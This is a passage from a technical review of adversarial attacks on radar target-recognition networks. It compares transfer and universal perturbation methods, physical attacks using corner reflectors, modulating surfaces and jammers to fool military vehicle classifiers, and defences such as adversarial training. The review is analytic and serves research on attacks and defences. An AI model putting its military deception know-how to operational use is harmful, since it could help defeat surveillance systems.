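| AlexNet | 16.9% | 36.4% | 34.6% |
| ResNet18 | 17.4% | 35.9% | 38.9% |
| SqueezeNet | 20.2% | 32.8% | 37.1% |
| ResNet50 | 13.5% | 31.6% | 36.3% |
| A-ConvNet | 19.1% | 30.9% | 56.5% |
| PVTv2 | 10.8% | 28.4% | 46.2% |
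| MobileNet | 14.0% | 25.2% | 45.4% |
| Average | 21.9% | 38.1% | 38.1% |

TBAA beats MI-FGSM with every surrogate, by 16 points on average, but the choice of surrogate makes a larger difference. Plain MI-FGSM on VGG16 does better than TBAA on eight of the other nine surrogates. A new method tested only on VGG16 could show a success rate of 63%, while the same method on MobileNet would reach 25%.

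The networks that were hardest to fool also made the best surrogates. This is partly an artefact, because VGG16's average as a victim excludes attacks from VGG16 itself, the strongest surrogate. But VGG16 and InceptionV3 are still the hardest to fool when those attacks are excluded for every network. A perturbation that fools a resistant network may have to disturb features that other networks also depend on, but the experiment did not test this.

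The figures also conflict with an early suggestion by H. Li and colleagues, reported in *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples*, that more complex networks are more vulnerable. Here the small A-ConvNet was the easiest to fool and the large VGG16 the hardest. A-ConvNet's vulnerability adds to the suspicion that its apparent resistance to the 2022 universal attack came from rescaling the patterns.

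The universal patterns of 2022 depended much less on the surrogate. This may be because one pattern has to work on many images, which already keeps it from relying on some of the surrogate's peculiarities. The studies differ in too many other ways to show whether this is the reason.

An attacker who doesn't know which surrogate is best can use several at once. Wan and colleagues attack a weighted sum of nine networks' scores. Against the tenth network, the average success of MI-FGSM rises from 21.9% with a single surrogate to 54.4% with nine, and that of TBAA from 38.1% to 77.2% (arithmetic). Adding surrogates therefore raised MI-FGSM's success twice as much as switching to TBAA with a single surrogate did. All ten networks were trained on the same images, so the ensemble may not help as much when the victim was trained on different data.

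Transfer between newer model designs can also be weak without methods designed to increase it. *MAS-PD* (2025) develops its attack on vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. It reports an average success rate of 68.82% against other transformers, compared with no more than 50% for the other methods tested. Against convolutional networks, it reports 67.14%, compared with less than 40% for the other methods.

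### TAN

The transferable adversarial network (TAN) of Meng Du and colleagues trains two networks against each other. A generator turns a clean image into an adversarial one, and an attenuator then slightly alters that image to try to restore the correct classification. If the perturbation still fools the surrogate after this change, it should depend less on fragile details that another network might not share.

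Let p_y be the probability that the surrogate gives the true class. For an untargeted attack, the generator minimises

L_G = ¼·[−log(1 − p_y(G(x)))] + ¼·[−log(1 − p_y(A(G(x))))] + ½·‖G(x) − x‖₂

The first term is large when the surrogate classifies the adversarial image correctly, and the second is large when the surrogate classifies it correctly after attenuation. The logarithmic term is 4.6 at p_y = 0.99 and 0.1 at p_y = 0.1. The last term penalises large changes to the image.

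The attenuator minimises

L_A = ¼·[−log p_y(A(x))] + ¼·[−log p_y(A(G(x)))] + ½·‖A(x) − x‖₂

The first term of the attenuator's loss trains it to preserve the class of clean images. Without that term and the penalty for large changes, the attenuator could replace its input with another image that the surrogate classifies correctly. The second term trains it to undo the attack. The generator trains on three batches for every one the attenuator trains on, so that the attenuator doesn't become too strong for the generator to learn anything.

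Meng Du and colleagues trained six networks on MSTAR and used each in turn as the surrogate. The generator reduced the surrogate's accuracy to below 5%, and the attenuator restored about 25 percentage points on average. For each surrogate, the next table shows the result on the most resistant victim among the other five networks. Low accuracy in the untargeted columns and a high share in the targeted columns favour the attacker.

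| Surrogate | Untargeted: accuracy left, TAN | Untargeted: accuracy left, older attacks | Targeted: share given the chosen label, TAN | Targeted: share given the chosen label, older attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 12.9% | 36.1% | 52.4% | 22.2% |
| GoogLeNet | 26.9% | 44.4% | 55.0% | 19.6% |
| InceptionV3 | 23.5% | 56.1% | 54.6% | 19.5% |
| MobileNet | 18.6% | 66.0% | 57.7% | 15.5% |
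| ResNet50 | 11.0% | 33.8% | 66.3% | 19.4% |
| ShuffleNet | 23.5% | 68.5% | 47.8% | 13.1% |

The older attacks are six gradient methods, including MI-FGSM. Their columns appear to give the worst result from any of the six, which would exaggerate TAN's lead over the best of them. However, Meng Du and colleagues report that TAN transferred best from every surrogate.

The perturbations were fairly small overall, with an average length below 3.7. On a 128 × 128 image with pixel values from 0 to 1, that corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 7 grey levels, compared with 16 for a universal pattern with every pixel at ±16. However, TAN doesn't limit the change to individual pixels, so it can concentrate its changes where they matter most.

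These perturbations fall mainly on the vehicle, whereas those from older attacks cover most of the image. This seems at odds with the results in *Transferability Analysis of Adversarial Examples in CNN-based SAR Image Classification*, where Kim, Han and colleagues computed perturbations on VGG16 for separate parts of the image and tested them on seven other networks. Background perturbations transferred in 33.3% of cases, shadow perturbations in 8.6% and vehicle perturbations in 4.9%.

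Kim and colleagues attribute this difference to overfitting, but the size of the perturbed area could explain much of it. The background covers most of a chip, and for two of the four algorithms they limited the change per pixel, not the total change. In the linear example, perturbing ten times as many pixels gives ten times the shift. TAN can change the vehicle's few pixels without a per-pixel limit. A fair comparison would give each region a perturbation of the same total size.

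TAN takes about 2 milliseconds per image, less than half the time of the fastest older attack. Meng Du and colleagues therefore say real-time attacks are possible, but the generator needs the clean image, which an outsider doesn't have.

### TUAN

A universal pattern avoids this problem. *Black-Box Universal Adversarial Attack for DNN-Based Models of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces the transferable universal adversarial network (TUAN), which is built around the same contest between a generator and an attenuator. TUAN produces one pattern for all images, so the pattern must survive attenuation on many vehicles and viewing angles.

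As in TAN, each of the two networks has its own loss. The generator's loss balances the attack's success against the perturbation's visibility, while the attenuator's loss pushes the generator toward a pattern that is harder to undo. Both networks use the U-Net design, which compresses an image and then rebuilds it, with direct connections that carry fine detail past the compressed stage. *Black-Box Universal Adversarial Attack for DNN-Based Models of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* presents U-Net as a way to learn more from few images, because radar images are hard to obtain.

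Wan and colleagues report that TUAN transfers better and is less visible than recent universal attacks, in both targeted and untargeted settings. But having few images does not necessarily justify training two extra networks. CosSim-UAP worked with only 32 photographs when it had full access to the network, so it would be the natural baseline for universal attacks with few images.

### Forcing a chosen label

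An untargeted attack on MSTAR succeeds if the model outputs any of the nine wrong labels. It therefore works on both networks even if the surrogate classifies a howitzer as a T-62 and the victim classifies it as a bulldozer. A targeted attack must make both networks rank the same class highest, which requires much closer agreement between them.

The TAN experiments show that targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones mainly when they must transfer to another model. With full access to the surrogate, the targeted attack succeeded on more than 97% of images, about as often as the untargeted one. Against the most resistant victim models, the untargeted attack caused errors on 73% to 89% of images, while the targeted attack produced the chosen label on only 48% to 66%.

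The older attacks lost even more. Their lowest targeted result, 13.1%, is barely above the roughly 10% of test images that already belong to the target class. Meng Du and colleagues average their targeted results over the target classes, which may hide large differences between classes. The universal patterns from 2022 pushed images towards "BMP-2" on all eight victim models, so an attacker might find that label easier to force than others.

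*Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack on Synthetic Aperture Radar (SAR) Image Recognition* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduces CL-TAA, an attack that uses contrastive learning to make targeted perturbations depend less on the surrogate. Contrastive learning trains a network to place related images close together in its internal representation and unrelated ones far apart, which often helps the network generalise. Zheng and colleagues report a significant improvement in transfer. They believe they are the first to study transferable targeted attacks on SAR models, but TAN had reported such attacks two years earlier.

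### Comparing the reported success rates

Reported improvements depend on the method chosen for comparison. Wan and colleagues say that TBAA with several surrogates raises success on MSTAR by 3% to 55%. The 3% is its lead over the best older method on AlexNet, and the 55% is its lead over the weakest method on A-ConvNet. The average gain over the best older method for each victim model is 14.5 points (arithmetic).

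An attack's improvement over other methods can be smaller when those methods are strong. *Optimal Adversarial Sample Generation Method in SAR ATR* (Su, Quan and Cai, 2026) combines several image transformations with several surrogate models. The attack reduces the victim models' average accuracy to 8.96%, but its reported average gain over other methods is only 2.25%.

The same algorithm gives different results in different papers. In TAN's comparison, the older attacks from a ResNet50 surrogate reduced every victim's accuracy to 33.8% or less. If that figure covers all six attacks, as the wording suggests, MI-FGSM caused errors on at least about two thirds of the images. Wan and colleagues ran MI-FGSM from a ResNet50 trained on the same dataset and fooled InceptionV3 on 21.0% of images and MobileNet on 22.9%. They had trained their networks on randomly flipped, rotated and brightened images,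 which may have made transfer harder. Because of such gaps, a success rate from one paper can't serve as the baseline for another.

A test also needs a comparison with random noise. Meng Du and colleagues compare TAN only with other attacks, so their published results don't show how noise alone would have affected the networks they attacked. Those networks include DenseNet121, a MobileNet and a ShuffleNet. Noise alone caused many errors in networks of these three families in the 2022 study but hardly any in the 2024 study.

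The choice of test images can also raise the figures. Kim and colleagues counted transfer only for perturbations that had already fooled the surrogate, which leaves out the attacker's failures against the surrogate itself. Wan and colleagues' ship results come from a test set of just 86 images. Each network classified about 60 of them correctly before the attack, so one image changes the success rate by more than 1.5 percentage points.

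A high average fooling rate does not guarantee success against a particular system. With nine surrogates, TBAA fooled PVTv2 on 92% of images but VGG16 on only 62%. Attackers can estimate this spread by leaving some of their own networks out of the surrogate set and testing the attack on them. But those networks were trained on the attacker's data, so the estimate may be much too optimistic if the opponent trained on images from another radar.

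## From altered pixels to altered radar echoes

An attacker who cannot break into the opponent's computers to edit the finished image has to change the radar echoes, so that the radar's processor forms an image containing the pattern. The pattern has to survive focusing, cropping and scaling, none of which the attacker controls.

*A Survey of Adversarial Attacks on SAR Target Recognition* (Ruan, Cui and colleagues, 2024) classifies attacks by where they intervene. Digital attacks change the finished image. Pseudo-physical attacks also change the finished image, but use only shapes that a model of radar reflection could produce. Physical attacks change how the target reflects the pulse, or change the returning signal itself. By this classification, the universal patterns tested in 2022 and 2024 were all digital.

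### Patterns that miss the crop

The attacker can't know exactly where the detector will set the edges of the chip, so part of the pattern may fall outside it and the rest may end up in the wrong place. In *ULAN*, Meng Du and colleagues call this "perturbation offset."

To measure its effect, they took a random 88 × 88 crop from each 128 × 128 MSTAR image, added a universal pattern, and put the result back into the larger image. They then took a second random crop for the network to classify. If both crops are uniformly random, the second contains about 70% of the perturbed area on average (calculated here).

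They compared their own pattern, which covers only the area around the vehicle, with patterns from three generator networks that cover the whole crop. The table gives arithmetic means over six victim networks.

| Method | Pattern size | Untargeted: accuracy left, aligned | Untargeted: accuracy left, offset | Targeted: share given the chosen label, aligned | Targeted: share given the chosen label, offset |
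|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ULAN | 44 × 44 | 20.3% | 20.9% | 84.9% | 81.1% |
| UAN | 88 × 88 | 15.2% | 38.0% | 91.4% | 47.5% |
| U-Net | 88 × 88 | 18.8% | 47.4% | 91.4% | 47.3% |
| ResNet generator | 88 × 88 | 24.5% | 47.7% | 85.4% | 45.4% |

When the patterns are aligned with the images, UAN's whole-image patterns do better than ULAN's. After the second crop, ULAN has lost almost none of its success, while the other three have lost about half of theirs in targeted attacks. Meng Du and colleagues conclude that whole-image patterns are likely to be ineffective when misaligned. That conclusion is too strong for untargeted attacks, because the displaced patterns still caused errors on roughly half of the images, and the networks were about 96% accurate before the attack.

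ULAN, the universal local adversarial network, produces its pattern in four steps:

1. A generator turns random noise into a pattern of 44 × 44 pixels, a quarter of the area of the crop.
2. A surrogate network shows which pixels matter most for its answer.
3. The software centres the pattern on those pixels, with a random shift of up to five pixels in each direction.
4. Training adjusts the generator to lower the victim's probability for the true class, with a penalty for large changes to the image.

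The second step uses layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the network's score for a class and divides it among the nodes of the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed. It repeats the division until it reaches the pixels. If node i contributes z_ij to the total input z_j of node j, its relevance is

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / z_j) · R_j

The sum stays roughly the same from layer to layer, so the final map shows how much of the score each pixel accounts for. In MSTAR images, the most relevant pixels lay mainly on and around the vehicle. The maps for different networks looked alike, so the attacker can use a surrogate's map in place of the victim's.

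The method needs few training images. With 50, five per vehicle type, the results differed by less than 5% from those with the full training set. But it needs the victim model during training, and Meng Du and colleagues leave a version for unknown models to future work.

Confining the pattern to the vehicle may also be less important than the comparison suggests. When the researchers enlarged ULAN's pattern to 88 × 88, so that it covered as much as the older ones, more than 80% of the attacked images still fooled the networks after an offset. They attribute this to the offsets used in ULAN's training. Whole-image patterns trained with random shifts might therefore have remained effective too, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

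ULAN's pattern is universal, but ULAN has to find the vehicle in each image to place it, so the attacker still needs access to the image. An object attached to the vehicle would solve this because it would move with the vehicle. But it would also turn with the vehicle, whereas ULAN's pattern always has the same orientation in the image.

### How an added echo changes a pixel

A radar processor first forms an image in which every pixel has an amplitude and a phase. This process is linear, so an additional echo adds its own contribution to each pixel. The recognition network normally receives only the amplitudes. If the scene gives a pixel the amplitude a, and the attacker's echo contributes b with a phase difference of φ, the network receives

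√(a² + b² + 2ab·cos φ)

For a = 100 and b = 16, the result is 116 if the two echoes are in step, 84 if they are exactly out of step and about 101 if they are a quarter of a cycle apart. Because the pulse travels out and back, moving the source of the extra echo a quarter of a wavelength towards the radar (about 8 mm for MSTAR's radar) changes the result from 116 to 84. On a completely black pixel, the same echo gives 16 whatever its phase, and no echo can make the pixel darker.

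The faint patterns of the digital attacks would be hard to reproduce with radar echoes, because they brighten some pixels and darken others across the whole chip. An attacker would have to know the phase of the scene's own echo at nearly every pixel and control the added echoes to within a few millimetres, for a flight path that the opponent chooses.

Strong echoes are easier to use because an added echo several times stronger than whatever lies beneath it makes the pixel bright at any phase. Most proposed physical attacks therefore add a few bright points instead of a faint pattern. Lemeire and colleagues argue that an attack has less need to be subtle because people find radar images so hard to read. Bright points may still give a defender something to look for.

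The limit on the attack also changes. A digital attack has a perturbation budget ε for each pixel, while an attack with reflectors is limited by their number and size. A fooling ratio of 60% is therefore a quite different achievement in the two cases.

### Reflectors, modulating surfaces and transmitters

Researchers have proposed three carriers for such changes. The comparison below concerns what each could do in principle.

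| Carrier | What it can add to the image | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive reflector | A bright point where it stands | A suitable metal shape and accurate placement | Returns a strong echo only over a limited range of angles |
| Modulating surface | Points away from its own position as well | Electronics that respond to the radar's pulses | The technology is still developing |
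| Transmitter | False echoes over a wide area, including the radar shadow | Equipment that receives each pulse and answers in step with it | Emits signals that an opponent may detect and locate |

Corner reflectors are the most common choice in the literature. They are cheap, need no power and emit nothing of their own.

A modulating surface changes the phase or strength of its echo while the radar passes. Changing the phase from one pulse to the next imitates a Doppler shift, so the processor places part of the echo in the wrong position along the flight path. One surface can therefore produce several points in the image. In an attack called MIGAA, the attacker places modulating surfaces around the target.

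A transmitter gives the attacker the most freedom. Ruan and colleagues envisage interference signals with finely adjustable amplitude and phase, unlike ordinary blanket jamming, which covers the whole image in noise and is therefore obvious. Using a transmitter also requires the most knowledge of the radar, because a signal with the wrong timing or frequency will not focus into the intended shape.

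### Simulated scatterers and materials

The first step from pixels towards objects was to restrict the changes a digital attack can make to an image. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* presents SMGAA, an attack that uses the attributed scattering centre model. This model describes the radar image of a simple reflector with a few parameters, such as its position and strength. The attacker adjusts those parameters instead of the individual pixels, so everything added to the image resembles the response of a real reflector.

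A perturbation that resembles a real reflector's echo may still be impossible to build. Lemeire and colleagues point out that SMGAA can put reflectors in the radar shadow, where no pulse arrives for them to reflect. Ruan and colleagues class SMGAA as pseudo-physical, together with OTSA, the attack in *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (2023). *SAR-AE-SFP* likewise objects that such work considers how targets scatter the pulse but leaves out the actual imaging process.

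One way to answer the objection is to check the altered image against simulated echoes. A Chinese study, *Amplitude-Modulation-Guided Generation of SAR Adversarial Examples*, presents SAR-AMAE, an attack that changes only the strength of a target's scattering centres and keeps the changes within the radar's dynamic range. The attack changes few pixels and fooled ten networks on an average of 35.81% of images.

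A more thorough approach, used in *SAR-SPA*, is to take a three-dimensional model of the target vehicle and change the parameters that govern how its surfaces scatter the radar pulse. A simulator called RaySAR then computes the echoes and forms the image, so the attacker never edits pixels directly.

Ruan and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *SAR-AE-SFP*, compare this attack with a digital universal perturbation on seven vehicle types. The table gives arithmetic averages of their results.

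| Victim networks | Random changes | Universal perturbation | SAR-SPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight convolutional networks | 3.1% | 51.8% | 70.8% |
| Two transformers | 1.2% | 21.1% | 23.1% |

SAR-SPA had the advantage on all eight convolutional networks, but its success rate varied greatly by vehicle. It succeeded on at least 76% of BMP-2 images with each of those networks, but on fewer than half of the ZIL-131 and ZSU-23-4 images with any network. In the 2022 study, where the attacker added pixel patterns to real images, the BMP-2 was among the most resistant types. A vehicle's vulnerability therefore depends on the attack and the data as well as the vehicle.

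The comparison is also uneven, because a universal perturbation can change each pixel only up to a set limit, while SAR-SPA changes material properties. It isn't clear what size of pixel change corresponds to a given change in material properties.

Such material properties can greatly affect an attack's success in a simulator. In an experiment with T-72 images, adding corner reflectors alone fooled the network on 12.2% of images. Changing the reflectors' surface roughness raised this to 85.6%, leaving the network 14.4% accurate. *Physics-Oriented Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Target Recognition* (Cui et al., 2023) reports the same accuracy for an attack that optimises the electromagnetic, structural and texture parameters of added scatterers.

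A simulator accepts any value for roughness or reflectivity, but a manufacturer would need a material that has those values at the radar's frequency. Lemeire and colleagues note that the material data RaySAR needs are scarce when discussing SAR-PATT, a 2025 attack that uses the same simulator. SAR-PATT covers parts of the target with triangles of reflective material whose physical properties are uncertain. The high success rates may therefore depend on surfaces that nobody can make.

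### Echoes that imitate a universal pattern

None of the attacks with scatterers tries to reproduce a universal perturbation. *SAR-GPA* (2022) does. The attacker first computes a universal pattern δ in the usual digital way, and then looks for a way of modulating the echo that produces something similar in the image. If P(s) is the pattern that results from a sequence s of phase changes, the task is in outline to minimise

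‖P(s) − δ‖

The solution uses the Adam optimiser. According to the paper's abstract, the resulting interference fooled three well-known recognition networks in simulations and was hard to see. SAR-PeGA, which Xia, Liu and Li published soon afterwards, appears to develop the same idea. Lemeire and colleagues write that SAR-PeGA also searches for the phase sequence whose effect comes closest to a universal perturbation, and that it uses a standard imaging algorithm to turn the modulated echoes into pixels.

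The distance between P(s) and the pattern δ is only an indirect measure of the attack's success. In the linear tank-and-truck classifier, an attack whose echoes have the right sign at 80% of the pixels and the wrong sign at the rest keeps only 60% of its effect. The errors could also fall on the pixels that matter most to the network, and the distance wouldn't account for that. Optimising the phase sequence directly for misclassification would avoid the problem.

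Published descriptions differ on what carries SAR-PeGA's perturbation. *ULAN* describes a transmitted two-dimensional jamming signal, while Lemeire and colleagues list SAR-PeGA among attacks that use modulating surfaces. The abstract of *SAR-GPA* may explain the difference, since it describes such surfaces as part of a deceptive jamming system. The distinction would matter in practice because a surface that only reflects is harder to detect than a transmitter.

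A more recent Chinese study, *A Countermeasure to SAR Recognition Based on an Active Jammer*, uses a transmitter. Its jammer divides the signal into segments with different phases and varies their amplitude. The researchers simulate the resulting echoes and test the attack on MSTAR.

Reproducing the pattern with radar echoes would still leave other difficulties. A universal perturbation has a fixed position in the chip, so a copy made of echoes can be misaligned with the crop, just as a digital one can. The copy's effect on each pixel also depends on the phase of the scene's own echo, which a simulation leaves out if it adds the pattern to the finished brightness image.

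### One arrangement for unknown viewing angles

Earlier reflector attacks assume that the attacker knows which direction the radar will look from and can point every reflector at it. Lemeire and colleagues, all at Adelaide University in Australia, dropped this assumption in SAIPAS, which they first published in November 2025. The US Air Force Office of Scientific Research funded the work.

SAIPAS looks for one arrangement of corner reflectors, on and around a vehicle, that causes errors from as many directions as possible. For N known views of the vehicle, it maximises the average loss

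(1/N) · Σₙ L( f( O(S, aₙ) + O(R, aₙ) ), y )

S is the scene with the vehicle, R the set of reflectors, aₙ the viewing angle and O the imaging process. L is the cross-entropy loss, f the network and y the true type.

This resembles the formula for a digital universal perturbation, except that a digital pattern adds the same values to every image. What the reflectors add changes with the radar's viewing angle, even though they stay in place. As the radar moves around them, one bright point fades and another appears.

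The arrangement is therefore universal across views of one target. Lemeire and colleagues compute a separate arrangement for each of the ten MSTAR vehicles, and the published rates are for each arrangement on its own vehicle. This is a small restriction for an attacker who wants to protect vehicles, because they know which vehicle they are equipping but not where the radar will be. It matters more for a claim about universal weaknesses in recognition networks, because SAIPAS doesn't show that one physical object can disguise many kinds of target.

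The software calculates the reflectors' echoes by tracing fifteen paths along which a pulse can bounce off one, two or all three plates of a corner. It then processes the result with the same steps as a radar processor and adds it to a real MSTAR image. The software also rotates and averages all the images of a vehicle to estimate the area it occupies, then locates that area in each image so that the reflectors keep their place relative to the vehicle even when it isn't exactly centred.

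The table shows the average fooling rates against AConvNet, with full knowledge of the network.

| Reflectors | What the attacker knows about the angle | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| Four, arranged at random | Nothing | 7.4% |
| Three, optimised | Nothing | 40.7% |
| Four, optimised | Nothing | 69.1% |
| Eight, optimised | Nothing | 82.2% |
| One, optimised | The angle to within 45° | 47.3% |
| One, optimised | The exact angle | Up to 99.2% |

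A corner reflector gives a strong return over about a quarter of a circle, so all-round coverage takes at least four. With eight, at least two give a strong return whichever side the radar is on.

The condition in the last row explains much of the success in earlier work. If the attacker knows the exact angle, the attack only has to fool the image it was optimised on. Lemeire and colleagues write that several earlier attacks, including SMGAA, implicitly worked under this condition. One well-placed reflector then does better than eight that have to work from all sides. With an uncertainty of 45°, the single reflector's fooling rate falls by about half, and four reflectors optimised for all angles do better.

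The random arrangements are a valuable control, which many digital studies lack. They show that four extra objects near a vehicle don't by themselves confuse the network. But their random tilts weaken the control. If the tilts were uniformly distributed, more than 40% of the reflectors would have returned almost nothing at MSTAR's most common viewing angles (calculated here from the paper's visibility rule). Random positions with sensible tilts would be a fairer comparison. Optimising only the positions, with suitable fixed orientations, gave 59.8%, so position probably accounts for much of the effect.

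The search method also made a large difference. With the same number of trials, four optimisers reached fooling rates between 35.0% and 63.6%. Lemeire and colleagues tuned the best one until it reached 69.1%. That figure may be slightly optimistic because they chose the settings by their fooling rate, though a better search might also find stronger arrangements.

"Unknown angle" mainly means an unknown compass direction. MSTAR's images of seven of the ten vehicles come from only two depression angles, 15° and 17°, while the other three also have images at 30° and 45°. The experiment therefore tests the full circle around each vehicle well, but gives little evidence of how most arrangements would perform when the radar points down more steeply.

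The attacker also needs a reasonably dense set of views. The fooling rate fell to 37.0% with one image for every 90° of azimuth, instead of the one for every 10° used in the standard experiment. Vehicle owners could image their own vehicles with radar or simulate the missing views, but either kind of image would differ from the opponent's.

Transfer between networks was uneven. Arrangements that Lemeire and colleagues computed on AConvNet worked well on other networks, and fooled AlexNet on 76.9% of images, a higher rate than on AConvNet itself. Arrangements computed on the other surrogates were less effective on networks other than their own surrogate. MobileNetV2 was the hardest to fool, whichever surrogate they used. It had been one of the easiest in the 2022 study, where even random noise caused it to make many errors. All the networks were trained on MSTAR, so this test doesn't show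 how much more effectiveness the arrangements might lose against networks trained on different data.

### What the simulations leave out

Lemeire and colleagues' model of a single corner reflector is based on earlier work that agreed closely with measurements. The interaction between reflectors and a vehicle is harder to model. Their simulation adds the reflectors' echoes to the vehicle's and ignores pulses that bounce between the two, so a reflector next to a metal hull could produce extra bright points that the optimisation doesn't include.

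The model also omits shadowing. A turret can hide a reflector from a radar on one side of the vehicle, but the reflector remains visible in the simulation. Lemeire and colleagues acknowledge that they may therefore overestimate the range of angles their arrangements cover. A reflector can also cast a shadow or block part of the vehicle's own echo, which would change the image in ways that adding a bright point does not.

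The strength of the echo is also uncertain. MSTAR stores brightness on a relative scale, so the brightness of a reflector of a given size can't be determined from the data. The researchers set the echo's peak to half the average maximum brightness of the vehicles, each seen from its brightest side. This choice is reasonable, but the fooling rate depends on it, and a real radar would apply its own scaling.

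In the field, someone would have to position and aim each reflector precisely. The optimisation doesn't account for whether a position is usable, so a reflector could block a sensor or stop a turret from turning. The arrangement is also designed for a stationary scene, so the reflectors may need remounting and realigning if the vehicle moves relative to its background. This is a considerable drawback for military vehicles, which rely partly on movement to survive.

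Rough surfaces, clutter and errors in the radar's flight path add further differences between simulation and reality. Some of these might weaken the attack, while others might strengthen it by causing additional errors in the network. Without measurements, neither the size nor the direction of their effect is known.

In an October 2026 revision, Lemeire and colleagues write that the literature contains no attack of this kind validated with a real radar in flight. They describe all evaluations in the field as simulations, even for attacks that their inventors call physical. The abstract of *SAR-GPA* mentions an "experiment" alongside its simulations, but no measured radar image. No later published trial appears to change this, although armed forces would have good reason to keep one secret.

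Researchers could run a first trial without a weapon system or an opponent's network. They could fly a radar around a parked vehicle, first without reflectors, then with randomly arranged reflectors and finally with an optimised arrangement, and run all the images through a network chosen beforehand. Comparing the network's results for the random and optimised arrangements would show how much of the simulated effect survives in real echoes.

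## Defences and how well they hold

The most established defence is adversarial training, in which a network learns from perturbed images with the correct labels. Other defences alter the image before classification or flag suspicious images. Tests of these defences on radar images have mostly used attacks computed separately for each image, so they give only indirect evidence of how well the defences work against universal perturbations.

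### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to lower the average loss on clean images. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the most harmful permitted version of each image:

min_θ (1/N) · Σₙ max_{‖δₙ‖∞ ≤ ε} L( f_θ(xₙ + δₙ), yₙ )

The maximum stands for an attacker who chooses a δₙ for each image, and the minimum for a defender who chooses the weights. Training alternates between the two:

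1. For each image in a batch, the algorithm searches for a harmful δₙ. It usually does so by projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several gradient steps and clips δₙ to the budget after each one.
2. It then updates the weights so that the network classifies the perturbed images correctly.

With ten PGD steps, each update takes about eleven gradient calculations instead of one.

Adversarial training with PGD also protects against universal patterns, as Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues point out in *Universal Adversarial Training* (2018). A universal δ within the budget is one of the changes an attacker could make to any image, so if no permitted change fools the network on an image, the universal pattern can't either. The protection holds only up to the budget used in training, and even within that budget PGD may miss the most harmful change.

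Defences of this kind usually lower accuracy on clean images. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reviews them and concludes that keeping clean accuracy high often takes millions of extra images, whereas the MSTAR training set has 2,747 images in total.

### Training against one shared pattern

A defender who is only concerned about universal attacks can solve an easier problem, in which the attacker must use the same δ for all images:

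min_θ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} (1/N) · Σₙ L( f_θ(xₙ + δ), yₙ )

The simplest defence is to compute one pattern in advance and add it to the training images. According to the survey by Zhang and colleagues, this helps only marginally, because the network learns to resist that pattern and the attacker can compute another. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) instead searches for new shared patterns during training, using PGD on the average loss over many images. The repeated searches make training slow.

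Shafahi and colleagues keep a single perturbation δ throughout training. For each batch, they update the network's weights once, move δ one step in the direction that raises the loss, and clip it. This takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training.

The method was tested on CIFAR-10 photographs with ε = 8/255, using a new universal pattern computed against each trained network. The table shows the networks' accuracy.

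| Training method | Clean images | Images with a universal pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| Per-image, one gradient step | 91.4% | 51.0% |
| Per-image, PGD | 87.3% | 86.1% |
| Universal, Adam steps for δ | 94.3% | 91.6% |
| Universal, sign-of-gradient steps for δ | 93.5% | 91.8% |

Universal training lowered clean accuracy by one or two points, compared with eight for PGD training. It also gave better accuracy under universal attack, although nothing in its objective protects against perturbations fitted to single images.

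Universal adversarial training prepares a model for a single perturbation that works across many images. A possible reason to use it for radar is that an outside attacker can rarely fit a perturbation to one image. However, it suits digital patterns, not corner reflectors, which don't produce one fixed perturbation. There appears to be no published test of this training on radar images.

### Democratic Training

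A more recent method repairs a finished network without computing any universal patterns. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, began by measuring how evenly activity spreads over the neurons of a layer. If p_k is neuron k's share of the activity, the layer's entropy is

H = −Σ p_k · log p_k

The entropy is low when a few neurons dominate. Universal patterns lowered it, most clearly in the deepest layers, which fits the theory that the pattern's features overpower those of the image.

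Democratic Training takes clean images and changes their pixels, within the budget, to make the entropy of a deep layer as low as possible. It then fine-tunes the network on these images and on clean ones, all with correct labels. The loss is a weighted sum:

L = α · L(low-entropy images) + (1 − α) · L(clean images)

The network learns to classify images correctly even when a few features dominate. The method needs at most 5% of the training data and took an average of 19 minutes per network.

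Sun and colleagues tested this defence on seven networks with targeted patterns. The attack's average success rate fell from 79.4% to 2.8%, and clean accuracy fell by about two percentage points. Accuracy on perturbed images rose from 12.6% to 69.3%, still below the repaired networks' accuracy of about 81% on clean images (calculated here). Many images therefore no longer received the attacker's label but still received a wrong one. The 69.3% figure is more useful to a defender who only needs the right vehicle type.

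Adversarial training gave mixed results in the same study. Fine-tuning on ten known patterns cut the success rate of targeted attacks to 22.3% without reducing clean accuracy, a larger gain than the survey's conclusion about fixed patterns would suggest. TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances clean and robust accuracy, cut the success rate to 2.2% but lowered clean accuracy by 11 points. Its reported accuracy on perturbed images, 81.6%, is higher than clean accuracy would be after that drop, so the averages may cover different sets of networks.

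All these tests used optical images. The closest to radar was EuroSAT, a collection of satellite photographs, where the attack success rate fell from 78.4% to 4.8% and clean accuracy fell by one point. The figures also appear to come from patterns computed on the networks before repair. An attacker who computed a new pattern on the repaired network might succeed more often.

Nobody appears to have tried Democratic Training on radar. Universal radar attacks are mostly untargeted and push images towards several labels, so the drop in entropy may be smaller. Measuring the drop would be worthwhile even without the defence, because it would test whether spurious features from the pattern dominate radar networks.

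### Adversarially trained radar networks

Adversarial training works on MSTAR, at least against small perturbations. In *ARMOR*, Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026) combined it with hardware design, because robust networks tend to be large and drones and satellites have little computing power. They trained three networks with ten-step PGD at ε = 8/255, then compressed them.

The compression removes filters one at a time, giving priority to those that save a lot of computation and contribute little to the network's output. It stops once robust accuracy has fallen by more than 5% of its original value. After further adversarial training, the software stores most weights as 8-bit integers. The researchers then build a circuit tailored to the compressed network on an FPGA, a chip with circuitry that engineers can configure for one task.

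The table gives the results on MSTAR. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly under a 20-step PGD attack with the same budget. The GPU times are for the networks before compression.

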